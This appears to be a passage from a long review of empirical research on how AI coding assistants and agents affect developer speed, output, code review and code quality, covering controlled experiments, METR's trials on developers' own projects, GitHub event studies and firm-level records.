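Since the chatbot group also had AI help, this experiment can't show how much time an agent saves over working by hand. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each solve one small Java task with a chat assistant and another without, in a random arrangement. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, convert percentages into grades, and calculate invoices by customer type and order amount. In the researchers' own trials, the assistant never solved the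 grading task on the first attempt from the description alone, so some participants had to repair its work.

The average time was 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant and 24 minutes 41 seconds without, a reduction of 41%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference was highly significant. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a modest open-weight model, with reasoning switched off, so a leading model might have done better.

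The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own code and asked the participant to find them. They added a third program with five faults that the participant had never seen.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 minutes 33 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 minutes 8 seconds |

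The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming but added 30 seconds to the later search, so it would take about 20 such searches to cancel the saving. A single missed fault could also cancel it, because one wrong invoice can take far longer than ten minutes to sort out.

Participants did not spend the time they saved on extra checking. Twenty-seven ran the test suite when they had the assistant, and 25 when they did not. Ten said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

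In larger applications too, passing tests is weak evidence that developers understand their code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application. One developer could not explain how their code worked, even though it passed most of the tests. Another gave a good explanation of code that failed most of them. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't estimate Copilot's effect on speed.

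For routine code, weaker understanding is often an acceptable tradeoff. A standard endpoint looks much like the others in the project, so a developer can work out its purpose again in a minute. The rule for who may read a note deserves closer attention because developers can't infer it from convention.

### Counting tasks instead of timing one

Short experiments cannot show whether a tool helps over months of ordinary work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a random subset of developers access to an autocomplete assistant. Developers who used it completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The individual experiments were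 noisy and their results varied. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

These results are older than their publication date. Paradis and colleagues were already discussing them in 2024, and the assistant only suggested code completions.

The 26% cannot be compared directly with the 55.8% from the web server task, partly because the companies assigned access and developers then decided whether to use the tool. Adoption averaged only about 60% after a year, according to MIT Sloan. Researchers can estimate the effect on actual users by comparing everyone who received access with everyone who did not, then scaling up the difference to account for adoption. If access raised output by 15% and led 60% of developers to adopt the tool, the estimated effect on those users would be 25%. In that case, a manager who buys licences for a whole department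 should expect a gain nearer 15%.

The other reason is that a count of tasks covers the whole working week. The field experiments counted pull requests, which also take time to plan, discuss and review. Suppose typing and debugging take up 40% of the time on a task, and an assistant halves that part. Each task then takes 20% less time, and the developer completes 25% more tasks in the same hours. A very large saving in coding time can therefore produce only a moderate rise in output.

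Pull request counts are an imperfect measure of output, because developers can split the same work into more pull requests and a small fix counts as much as a new feature. Borg and colleagues note that Cui and colleagues measured quality only by the rate of successful builds, which fell at Accenture but showed no difference in the combined data.

### Why there is no average speedup

The results of these experiments are hard to combine into one percentage. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI assistants and developer productivity and concluded that pooling the results statistically was not feasible. They found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, while a typical study used five. Even completion time could mean a stopwatch reading, an estimated percentage, a rating or a remark in an interview.

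| Experiment | What people worked on | Did chance decide who had AI? | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A JavaScript web server | Yes | 55.8% faster on average |
| Paradis and colleagues | A logging service at Google | Yes | About 21% less time |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | A search feature in a Java web application | No | 30.7% lower median time |
| Oertel and colleagues | Single Java methods | Yes | 41% lower average time |
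| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work at three companies | Yes, for access | 26.08% more completed tasks |

Some of the differences between the figures come only from how they are calculated. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each, which matches Google's figure. But the match may be a coincidence, because Google's trial timed a single afternoon's work and the other counted months of pull requests.

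The choice of measure also affects whether AI appears to help at all. Wittig and colleagues found that opinions and general impressions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. Borg and colleagues describe a trial with 51 developers at one company. Activity records showed no statistically significant effect of Copilot, yet 84% of participants in the accompanying surveys and diaries reported positive changes in their daily work. The trial was small and could have missed a real benefit, so the developers may still have been right.

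### What the tasks leave out

Experimental tasks come with a written specification and, usually, a test suite that shows when the work is done. Both take considerable effort to produce in ordinary work. In the invented booking endpoint example, the developer spent 5 minutes writing the request and 12 checking the draft, and saved 30 minutes out of 60. If researchers supplied the specification and the tests, writing the request might take 1 minute and checking the draft 2, and the same agent would appear to save 44 minutes. Participants in the Java experiment by Oertel and colleagues even received the expected result for a failed test, which removed part of the oracle problem.

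Unfamiliar code can inflate the benefit as well. One participant in the RecipeFinder experiment had not programmed in Java for 15 years and had never used Spring Boot, and said the task would have taken much longer without AI. The assistant replaced hours of reading documentation, which a developer who adds a search filter to the same application every month would not need to do. Familiarity may even reverse the result. Hora and Robbes note that METR's 2025 trial on developers' own projects found that AI increased completion time by 19%.

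The benefit also depends on the task being routine. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small comparison on specialised industrial work. On the first of two days, developers with an agent finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit, and those without AI finished 9 of 12. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. These are too few attempts to establish a general slowdown, but they suggest that a figure measured on a web application may not apply to other kinds of programming.

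Although the percentages from these experiments leave out review, release and later faults, they may understate the time current tools save on a standard endpoint. None of the experiments timed a developer using a leading agent from late 2026 on an ordinary CRUD feature. Current models need fewer repairs than GPT-4.1 or the Copilot of 2023, and a developer can do something else while an agent runs.

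A much larger experiment may help to separate these effects. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day trial at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. The 6,806 employees were due to receive no AI, a weaker assistant or a stronger one for 14 programming tasks. Half the tasks were specified formally, and half were described in interviews with a non-technical colleague. The researchers have not published results. Comparing the two kinds of task should show how much of the benefit depends on someone else having written a clear specification. The trial will show less about the easiest routine work, because the researchers removed every task that the strongest available model could solve at the first attempt.

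## Timed experiments on developers' own projects

In most of the small-task experiments, participants worked with unfamiliar code and a written specification. At work, developers often know the code well and rely on unwritten requirements. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials under these conditions.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects between February and June 2025. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The projects included GHC, a compiler for Haskell, and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript.

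The trial worked as follows.

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up long ones so that most would take two hours or less.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer asked for. The recorded time included those changes but not the wait for the review.

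On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. The developers finalized their task lists before the coin flip, so splitting the same work into more pull requests could not make the result for AI look better.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The result is a change in time:

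*Change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1*

A positive figure means slower work and a negative one means faster work. The plain averages give an increase of 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that in effect compares tasks with the same forecast:

*log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)*

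Here AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, and e^b − 1 gives the percentage change. The estimate was an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

The slowdown did not depend much on how the researchers measured it. Developers reported their own working times. On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length. About 12% of tasks had no finished review. When the researchers added an hour for review changes to these tasks in one group but not the other, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. But the trial had only 16 developers, and one with other projects might have found something different.

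### Believed and measured speed

Before the coin flips, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their later estimate implies about 80 minutes with it, but the actual time was about 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

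The developers misjudged how long tasks with AI would take overall, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions for these tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

This mistake may have contributed to the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Some may have preferred AI because it made the work easier. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

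The gap is also a reason to be cautious about more recent estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs, such as a dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but matters little to the project. METR warns that respondents may be overestimating, as the trial participants did. Subtracting the trial's gap of 40 percentage points would not correct the survey, because the tools and the people were different.

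### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five.

| Explanation | What it concerns | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much from AI | Use of the tool | The forecasts and later estimates |
| Developers knew the projects very well | Familiarity | Larger slowdowns on familiar kinds of task |
| The projects were large and complex | Project size | Developers' reports |
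| AI output was often unusable | Reliability, made worse by size and high standards | Developers accepted less than 44% of Cursor's output |
| AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down | Unwritten standards, and familiarity | Developers' reports |

The evidence on familiarity is the most direct. In the second half of the trial, developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with each type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as before a commit) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.

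This finding complicates the claim that assistants help with routine work. Models do better on familiar code, but developers have less to gain from an assistant when they also know the task well. Someone who has written 40 similar endpoints in the same application may finish the next one before an assistant's draft is ready to merge.

The evidence on project size is weaker, because the trial had no small projects for comparison. Developers said AI did worse in large, complex code. One said an assistant made odd changes elsewhere in the project, which took time to find and remove.

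Unwritten standards caused a different kind of error. One developer said a line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, but the model had no information about the data the code would handle. Code for permissions and business rules depends on such information more than a standard endpoint does.

Reviewers also expect more than working code. When agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some of the projects' tasks alone, they often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke formatting rules. Newer agents still have this problem. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects.

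Unreliable output takes time to check and fix. In the 2025 trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the code by hand. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but the reduction did not make up for the added work and waiting.

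Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including cheating and the use of outdated models. Nine others remain unclear. For example, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI, which might mean they did more than the task required. But the difference could be due to chance, and developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest. Practice with Cursor made no clear difference over the first 50 hours. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which could reflect skill or one unusual person. All of these comparisons use small subsets of the data, and the researchers call them speculative.

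### The follow-up published in February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. The results appeared in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part before. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer or less mature. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

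The table uses the same signs as METR (2026), where a negative change means that tasks took less time with AI. Some secondary accounts reverse the signs.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest faster work, but both intervals include zero, so neither establishes a time saving on its own. More seriously, METR considers the data unreliable. Most of the known problems probably make AI look less useful than it was. METR states which way the first two problems in the table below bias the results, and the direction for the others follows from how the trial worked.

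| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI | Too small, because the most enthusiastic users are missing |
| 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do by hand | Too small, because tasks with large expected savings are missing |
| Lower pay gave people less reason to accept working without AI | Too small, because it probably added to the first two problems |
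| Some developers did not finish tasks on which they could not use AI | Too small, if they gave up on the longest ones |
| Some ran agents while working on something else | Unclear: counting the whole run makes AI look slow, but leaving out interruptions makes it look fast |
| The finished work differed in quality, documentation or tests | Unclear: it depends on which version was better |

If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts four of them to 24 minutes and the other six to 57 minutes, so all ten take 438 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds the first four, the remaining six take 342 minutes instead of 360, and the measured saving is 5%.

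One participant described doing almost exactly this, avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The missing tasks may well include much of the boilerplate, since a developer who normally leaves it to an agent has little desire to write it by hand. If so, the follow-up provides the least evidence about the work people most often recommend these tools for.

METR notes that these selection effects seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. Based partly on conversations with participants, it thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it describes the trial data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

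### Tasks that developers expected AI to shorten

METR published the follow-up data, so others could check whether AI helped more on some tasks than on others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), published under a pseudonym in March 2026, tests this. It groups the tasks by the developers' own forecasts.

| Tasks | Estimated time saved with AI |
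|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% |
| Forecast saving of at least 60 minutes | 12% |
| Forecast saving of less than 60 minutes | 5% |

The pattern resembles that in the 2025 trial, where AI did best on the tasks where developers expected it to help most. But TFD gives no confidence intervals, and its 60-minute threshold was chosen partly because higher thresholds seemed to produce larger differences. The gap between 12% and 5% could therefore shrink or disappear in new data.

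These figures also show the developers' optimism. A 12% saving equals 60 minutes only on a task that takes more than eight hours by hand, so the average saving probably fell well short of the forecast on most tasks in the first group.

The result only slightly supports the claim about routine work, because an expected saving of an hour is a poor indicator that a task is routine. A 50-minute endpoint that the developer expects to finish in 10 minutes with AI falls into the second group, even though the expected saving is 80%. A difficult redesign expected to take seven hours instead of eight falls into the first. Sorting tasks by expected percentage saving, as in the 2025 trial, would be a better indicator, but it would still measure what developers expected of AI, not whether the task followed a known pattern.

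TFD also tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. Its estimated saving rose to 20% when it assumed that half the data was missing and that AI was especially helpful in that half. This illustrates how much selection could matter, but the 20% follows from the assumptions and was not measured.

### A design in which everyone uses AI

A trial avoids most of these problems if nobody has to work without AI and everybody gets the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (one that gives a trained model further training). The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

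The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't show how either group compares with people working by hand, and its task, optimising a research script, is not routine work. But the result suggests that a change of model alone can have a large effect on working time, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to how quickly the same developers would work with the tools of late 2026.

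### Why the two groups of experiments disagree

| | Small-task experiments | Experiments on developers' own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Set by the researchers, with a written specification | Chosen by the developer |
| Code | New or unfamiliar | Familiar, and in 2025 mostly large and old |
| Finished when | The solution is valid, usually because it passes tests | The developer is satisfied and has dealt with any review |
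| Change in time with AI | About 21% to 56% less | 19% more in 2025, then 4% to 18% less |

Differences in the tools cannot explain why the 2025 METR trial found a slowdown when earlier experiments had found time savings. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, freelancers with an assistant finished a web server sooner than those without one, even though their assistant was much weaker than the METR developers' tools. If all the experiments had used the same tools, the gap between the earlier results and METR's might have been even wider.

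Better tools are a more plausible reason for the change between METR's two trials. The best evidence is the −18% result for the ten returning developers, who still had their experience. But the earlier +19% is for all 16 developers, not just those ten, and the tasks and pay had also changed. The two intervals also overlap between +2% and +9%, so part of the apparent improvement may be chance.

Professional experience doesn't explain the disagreement either. The engineers in Google's trial and nearly all the developers in the Java experiment by Borg and colleagues were professionals, and both groups were faster with AI. But neither group had worked on the code before, and slowdowns in the 2025 trial were larger on familiar tasks, so familiarity is the best-supported explanation.

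In the follow-up, the new recruits saved an estimated 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the returning developers, even though some of the recruits' projects were smaller and newer. If large, mature projects were the main obstacle to saving time, the recruits should have saved more. The follow-up therefore doesn't support the idea that a smaller codebase is enough to produce a large saving. But the intervals around these estimates are too wide to rule out an effect of size, and the people most enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to stay out of the new group.

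The type of task probably matters, especially what a developer must know to finish it. Length is not the explanation, since participants in METR's 2025 trial said their tasks were among the smaller ones in their normal work. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server task came with visible tests and probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data. A change to GHC, by contrast, has to satisfy reviewers whose expectations are only partly written down. Changes after review took little extra time, an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, and chance could explain the difference. Developers seem to have met most of the reviewers' expectations before submitting, by checking and rewriting the AI's code.

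No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and none of METR's published estimates separates routine tasks from the rest. CRUD work can resemble either group. A contractor adding a booking endpoint to an unfamiliar Spring Boot application is in a similar position to the participants in the Java experiment, so a time saving of around 30% is a reasonable first guess. The 2025 trial suggests a smaller benefit for a maintainer adding the same endpoint to an application she has worked on for five years. Nobody has yet timed such a maintainer using the agents of late 2026.

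## Records from repositories and firms

METR's follow-up lost people and tasks because some developers refused to work without AI. Researchers can avoid that problem by studying records of ordinary work, which also cover far more people. But developers and firms decide when to start using AI, so researchers need another way to make a fair comparison.

### What work records contain

Suppose a developer adds a "cancel" button to the meeting-room application. She saves her work in three commits, opens a pull request, fixes a mistake a colleague points out, and merges the change. Two weeks later the team publishes a release, a numbered version of the software. Each of these steps leaves an entry with a name and a time.

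| Stage | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Lines, commits and pull requests per developer | Hours worked, and anything done in meetings or on paper |
| Review | How long a pull request stayed open, who commented, how often the author revised it | Whether the reviewer really read the code |
| Release | New versions, or finished items in a task tracker | Whether the result is useful to anyone |

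Records don't directly measure how long people spend working, because a three-hour gap between two commits could be three hours of hard thinking or time away from work. Figures for hours saved come mostly from surveys. Records can show whether people finish more work after they start using AI, and at which stage the extra work piles up.

### Estimating an effect without random assignment

Suppose Ana starts using an agent in March, and her pull requests rise from 10 a month to 15. Over the same period, Ben, who doesn't use AI, goes from 10 to 12, perhaps because a deadline is approaching. Subtracting his increase of 2 from her increase of 5 gives an estimated effect of 3 pull requests a month. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the agent Ana's output would also have risen by 2.

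In a staggered comparison, developers start using an AI assistant at different times. Researchers align them by starting month and compare each with developers who haven't started yet or never do. A March deadline is then less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI, because other developers start in June or September. An event study reports the difference for each week or month before and after the start. If developers were already pulling ahead of the comparison group before they started using the assistant, something else was probably responsible.

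A steady commit rate before Ana installed the agent is some evidence that the agent caused the later increase, but it doesn't prove it. She may have installed the agent because she was about to begin a large project, in which case her commits would have risen anyway.

### More commits than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ran event studies on more than 100,000 developers with public GitHub projects. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. They matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption might have been using AI privately.

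To estimate how much of the increase in commits comes from developers adopting tools at busy times, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, but some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. The increases for agents are much larger.

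| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

The paper's headline figures for commits, 40%, 140% and 180%, are rounded running totals of the second row. The increase in releases is quoted as either 20%, which is the effect of supervised agents alone, or 30%, which also includes the effect of autocomplete. Autonomous agents add nothing to releases because they cannot publish one themselves. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper uses the totals, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

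The totals combine different groups of people. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and nobody followed one group through all three generations.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. This matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company with full-time programmers should expect an increase closer to 62%.

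The release estimate is the least reliable of these estimates. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly changed among adopters of Codex and of GitHub's supervised agent. A release can also contain one small fix or fifty features, and an internal booking list may never have a numbered release. The result is decent evidence that shipping grew less than coding, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

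Software that reaches the public shows a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months, and the share of those apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may have no more attention to give. Neither explanation is very informative about business software, whose users are usually employees with no choice of app.

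### Output across 718 firms

Company records reflect work on business software more closely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and items in Jira, a task tracker. The study compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times. This method depends on the assumption that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

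| Change after a firm adopted the tools | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects in Jira | No significant change | No significant change |

For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three coding increases for agents were.

These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are measured across whole firms, including employees who never open the tool. Such non-users also diluted the effects in the field experiments by Cui and colleagues.

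Output may still have risen despite the Jira result. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a gain of 5% or 10% remains possible. The tasks might also have grown, so that the same number represented more work. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

The paper attributes the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the paper's model, AI affects the quality of code as well as its quantity, so reviewers can face more changes and need more time for each.

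### The arithmetic of a partial speedup

Even if AI-written code were perfect, delivery would speed up less than coding. Suppose a feature takes ten working days from request to release, and coding takes three of them. The other seven are spent agreeing what to build, then reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes 8.5 days, a reduction of 15%. If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take seven days, a reduction of 30%.

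*New total = 1 − coding share + (coding share ÷ speedup)*

Amdahl's law describes a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program, and a similar limit applies to coding assistants. A 15% cut in time per feature allows about 18% more features in the same hours, and a 30% cut allows about 43% more.

The calculation holds only if the other steps take as long as before. If the AI-written change is longer and takes an extra day and a half to review, halving the coding time saves no time overall.

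Small routine changes can reach this limit sooner than large ones. A standard endpoint might take an hour to write and then wait eight working hours for a reviewer. Halving the writing time shortens the total by less than 6%. The developer still gains half an hour for other work, so a tool can save a lot of working time on routine code without anyone outside the team noticing faster delivery.

Demirer and colleagues make a stronger claim than the calculation above, which lets people spend the time they save on planning, reviewing and testing the next feature. Their model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, and extra code is worth little without more of that effort. Economists call such inputs complements. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, at 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in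 fixed proportions, and above one, either can largely replace the other.

Their model treats software as a chain in which lines make up files, files make up commits, and so on up to releases. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A*, output at the next stage is multiplied by

*(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

The 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and the −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives the following.

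| Stage | Formula | Measured for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 |

The formula implies that a tool that only writes code could raise releases by at most about 9%, no matter how much it writes. Autocomplete had apparently already raised them by about that much.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose two numbers to match five. They call the exercise suggestive. Wordy AI code, which adds lines but little else, may also explain part of the steep drop from lines to files. It can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. The assumption that human effort is fixed is the most doubtful part, because a developer who finishes coding early can review a colleague's work.

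The formula, which is based on autocomplete, underpredicts the effect of supervised agents on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds, presumably because agents also help with those stages directly. The limit therefore depends on what the tools can do and should loosen if they become reliable at testing and review.

### A firm where the reviewers ran out of time

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are more likely to show what is possible than what is typical.

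The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A staggered comparison estimates that developers' own use of AI multiplied their pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the rise occurred among both users and non-users, and it is unclear from the data whether AI caused it, for example through automated review. Other methods that treat adoption as a single step give average effects from 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were not clearly different from zero.

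The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet a public target.

Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People did more reviewing than before, but the company closed most of the gap by moving review to automated tools.

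| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI-written changes that a person reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

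Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it is weaker evidence about slow or hidden faults, because developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. A missing permission check like the one that let Ben read Ana's note can go unnoticed for months, and a falling share of the company's code now gets the human review that might catch it. Some of the gain in output may therefore come from skipping human checks.

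He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A corrected form label is a good candidate, but a change to who may cancel a booking is not, even if both are three lines long.

The firm's records offer mixed evidence on routine work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of pull requests per developer was 1.8 times its earlier level. Features had grown by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, while upkeep (updating dependencies, writing tests and documentation, cleaning up) had grown only at the overall rate. If AI helped mainly with chores, upkeep should have grown fastest. But the categories come from the titles of pull requests, and a "feature" may itself be routine work, such as another endpoint much like the existing ones. The difference by age of code was clearer. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since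 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where chance could explain the increase. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects, though the newer repositories also used more modern languages and frameworks.

Other firms also seem to have trouble getting code from writing to release. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code after each change. Across 28 million runs, activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the version from which it releases, fell 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These figures don't separate teams that use AI from teams that don't, so they are consistent with the bottleneck explanation but don't test it.

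### Code quality after adopting Cursor

Less review would matter little if the code were as good as before. An earlier staggered comparison, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), measured code quality in open-source projects. The researchers searched GitHub for Cursor editor configuration files and took the first such file in a project as a sign that it had adopted Cursor. They compared 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

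The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was clearly above normal.

The effect on the code lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Much of this was because the projects had grown. After adjusting for size and pace of growth, the researchers found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. That 9% is the best estimate of Cursor's own effect on complexity.

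The speed gain seems more likely to have vanished because many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it than because of complexity. In months when developers were still editing the configuration files, the projects continued to move faster. Complexity does slow later work, but the researchers estimate that it would have to triple to cancel the gain completely.

This also helps reconcile the study with the newer ones. Demirer and colleagues still measured an increase in commits after 30 weeks, and at the company with the doubling target, the heaviest users gained most. The tools had improved by then, and a company can keep its staff using a tool that volunteers would abandon. The Cursor results describe the tools of 2024 and early 2025, so the two-month limit is out of date. More code probably still means more upkeep, since that doesn't depend on who writes the code.

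### Which kinds of change get merged

None of the records discussed so far separates routine changes well from other changes. Pull requests written by coding agents offer a more direct test, because researchers can sort them by type and see which ones maintainers accept. Many studies of these pull requests use AIDev, a collection from five agents on GitHub. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes AIDev and the research based on it.

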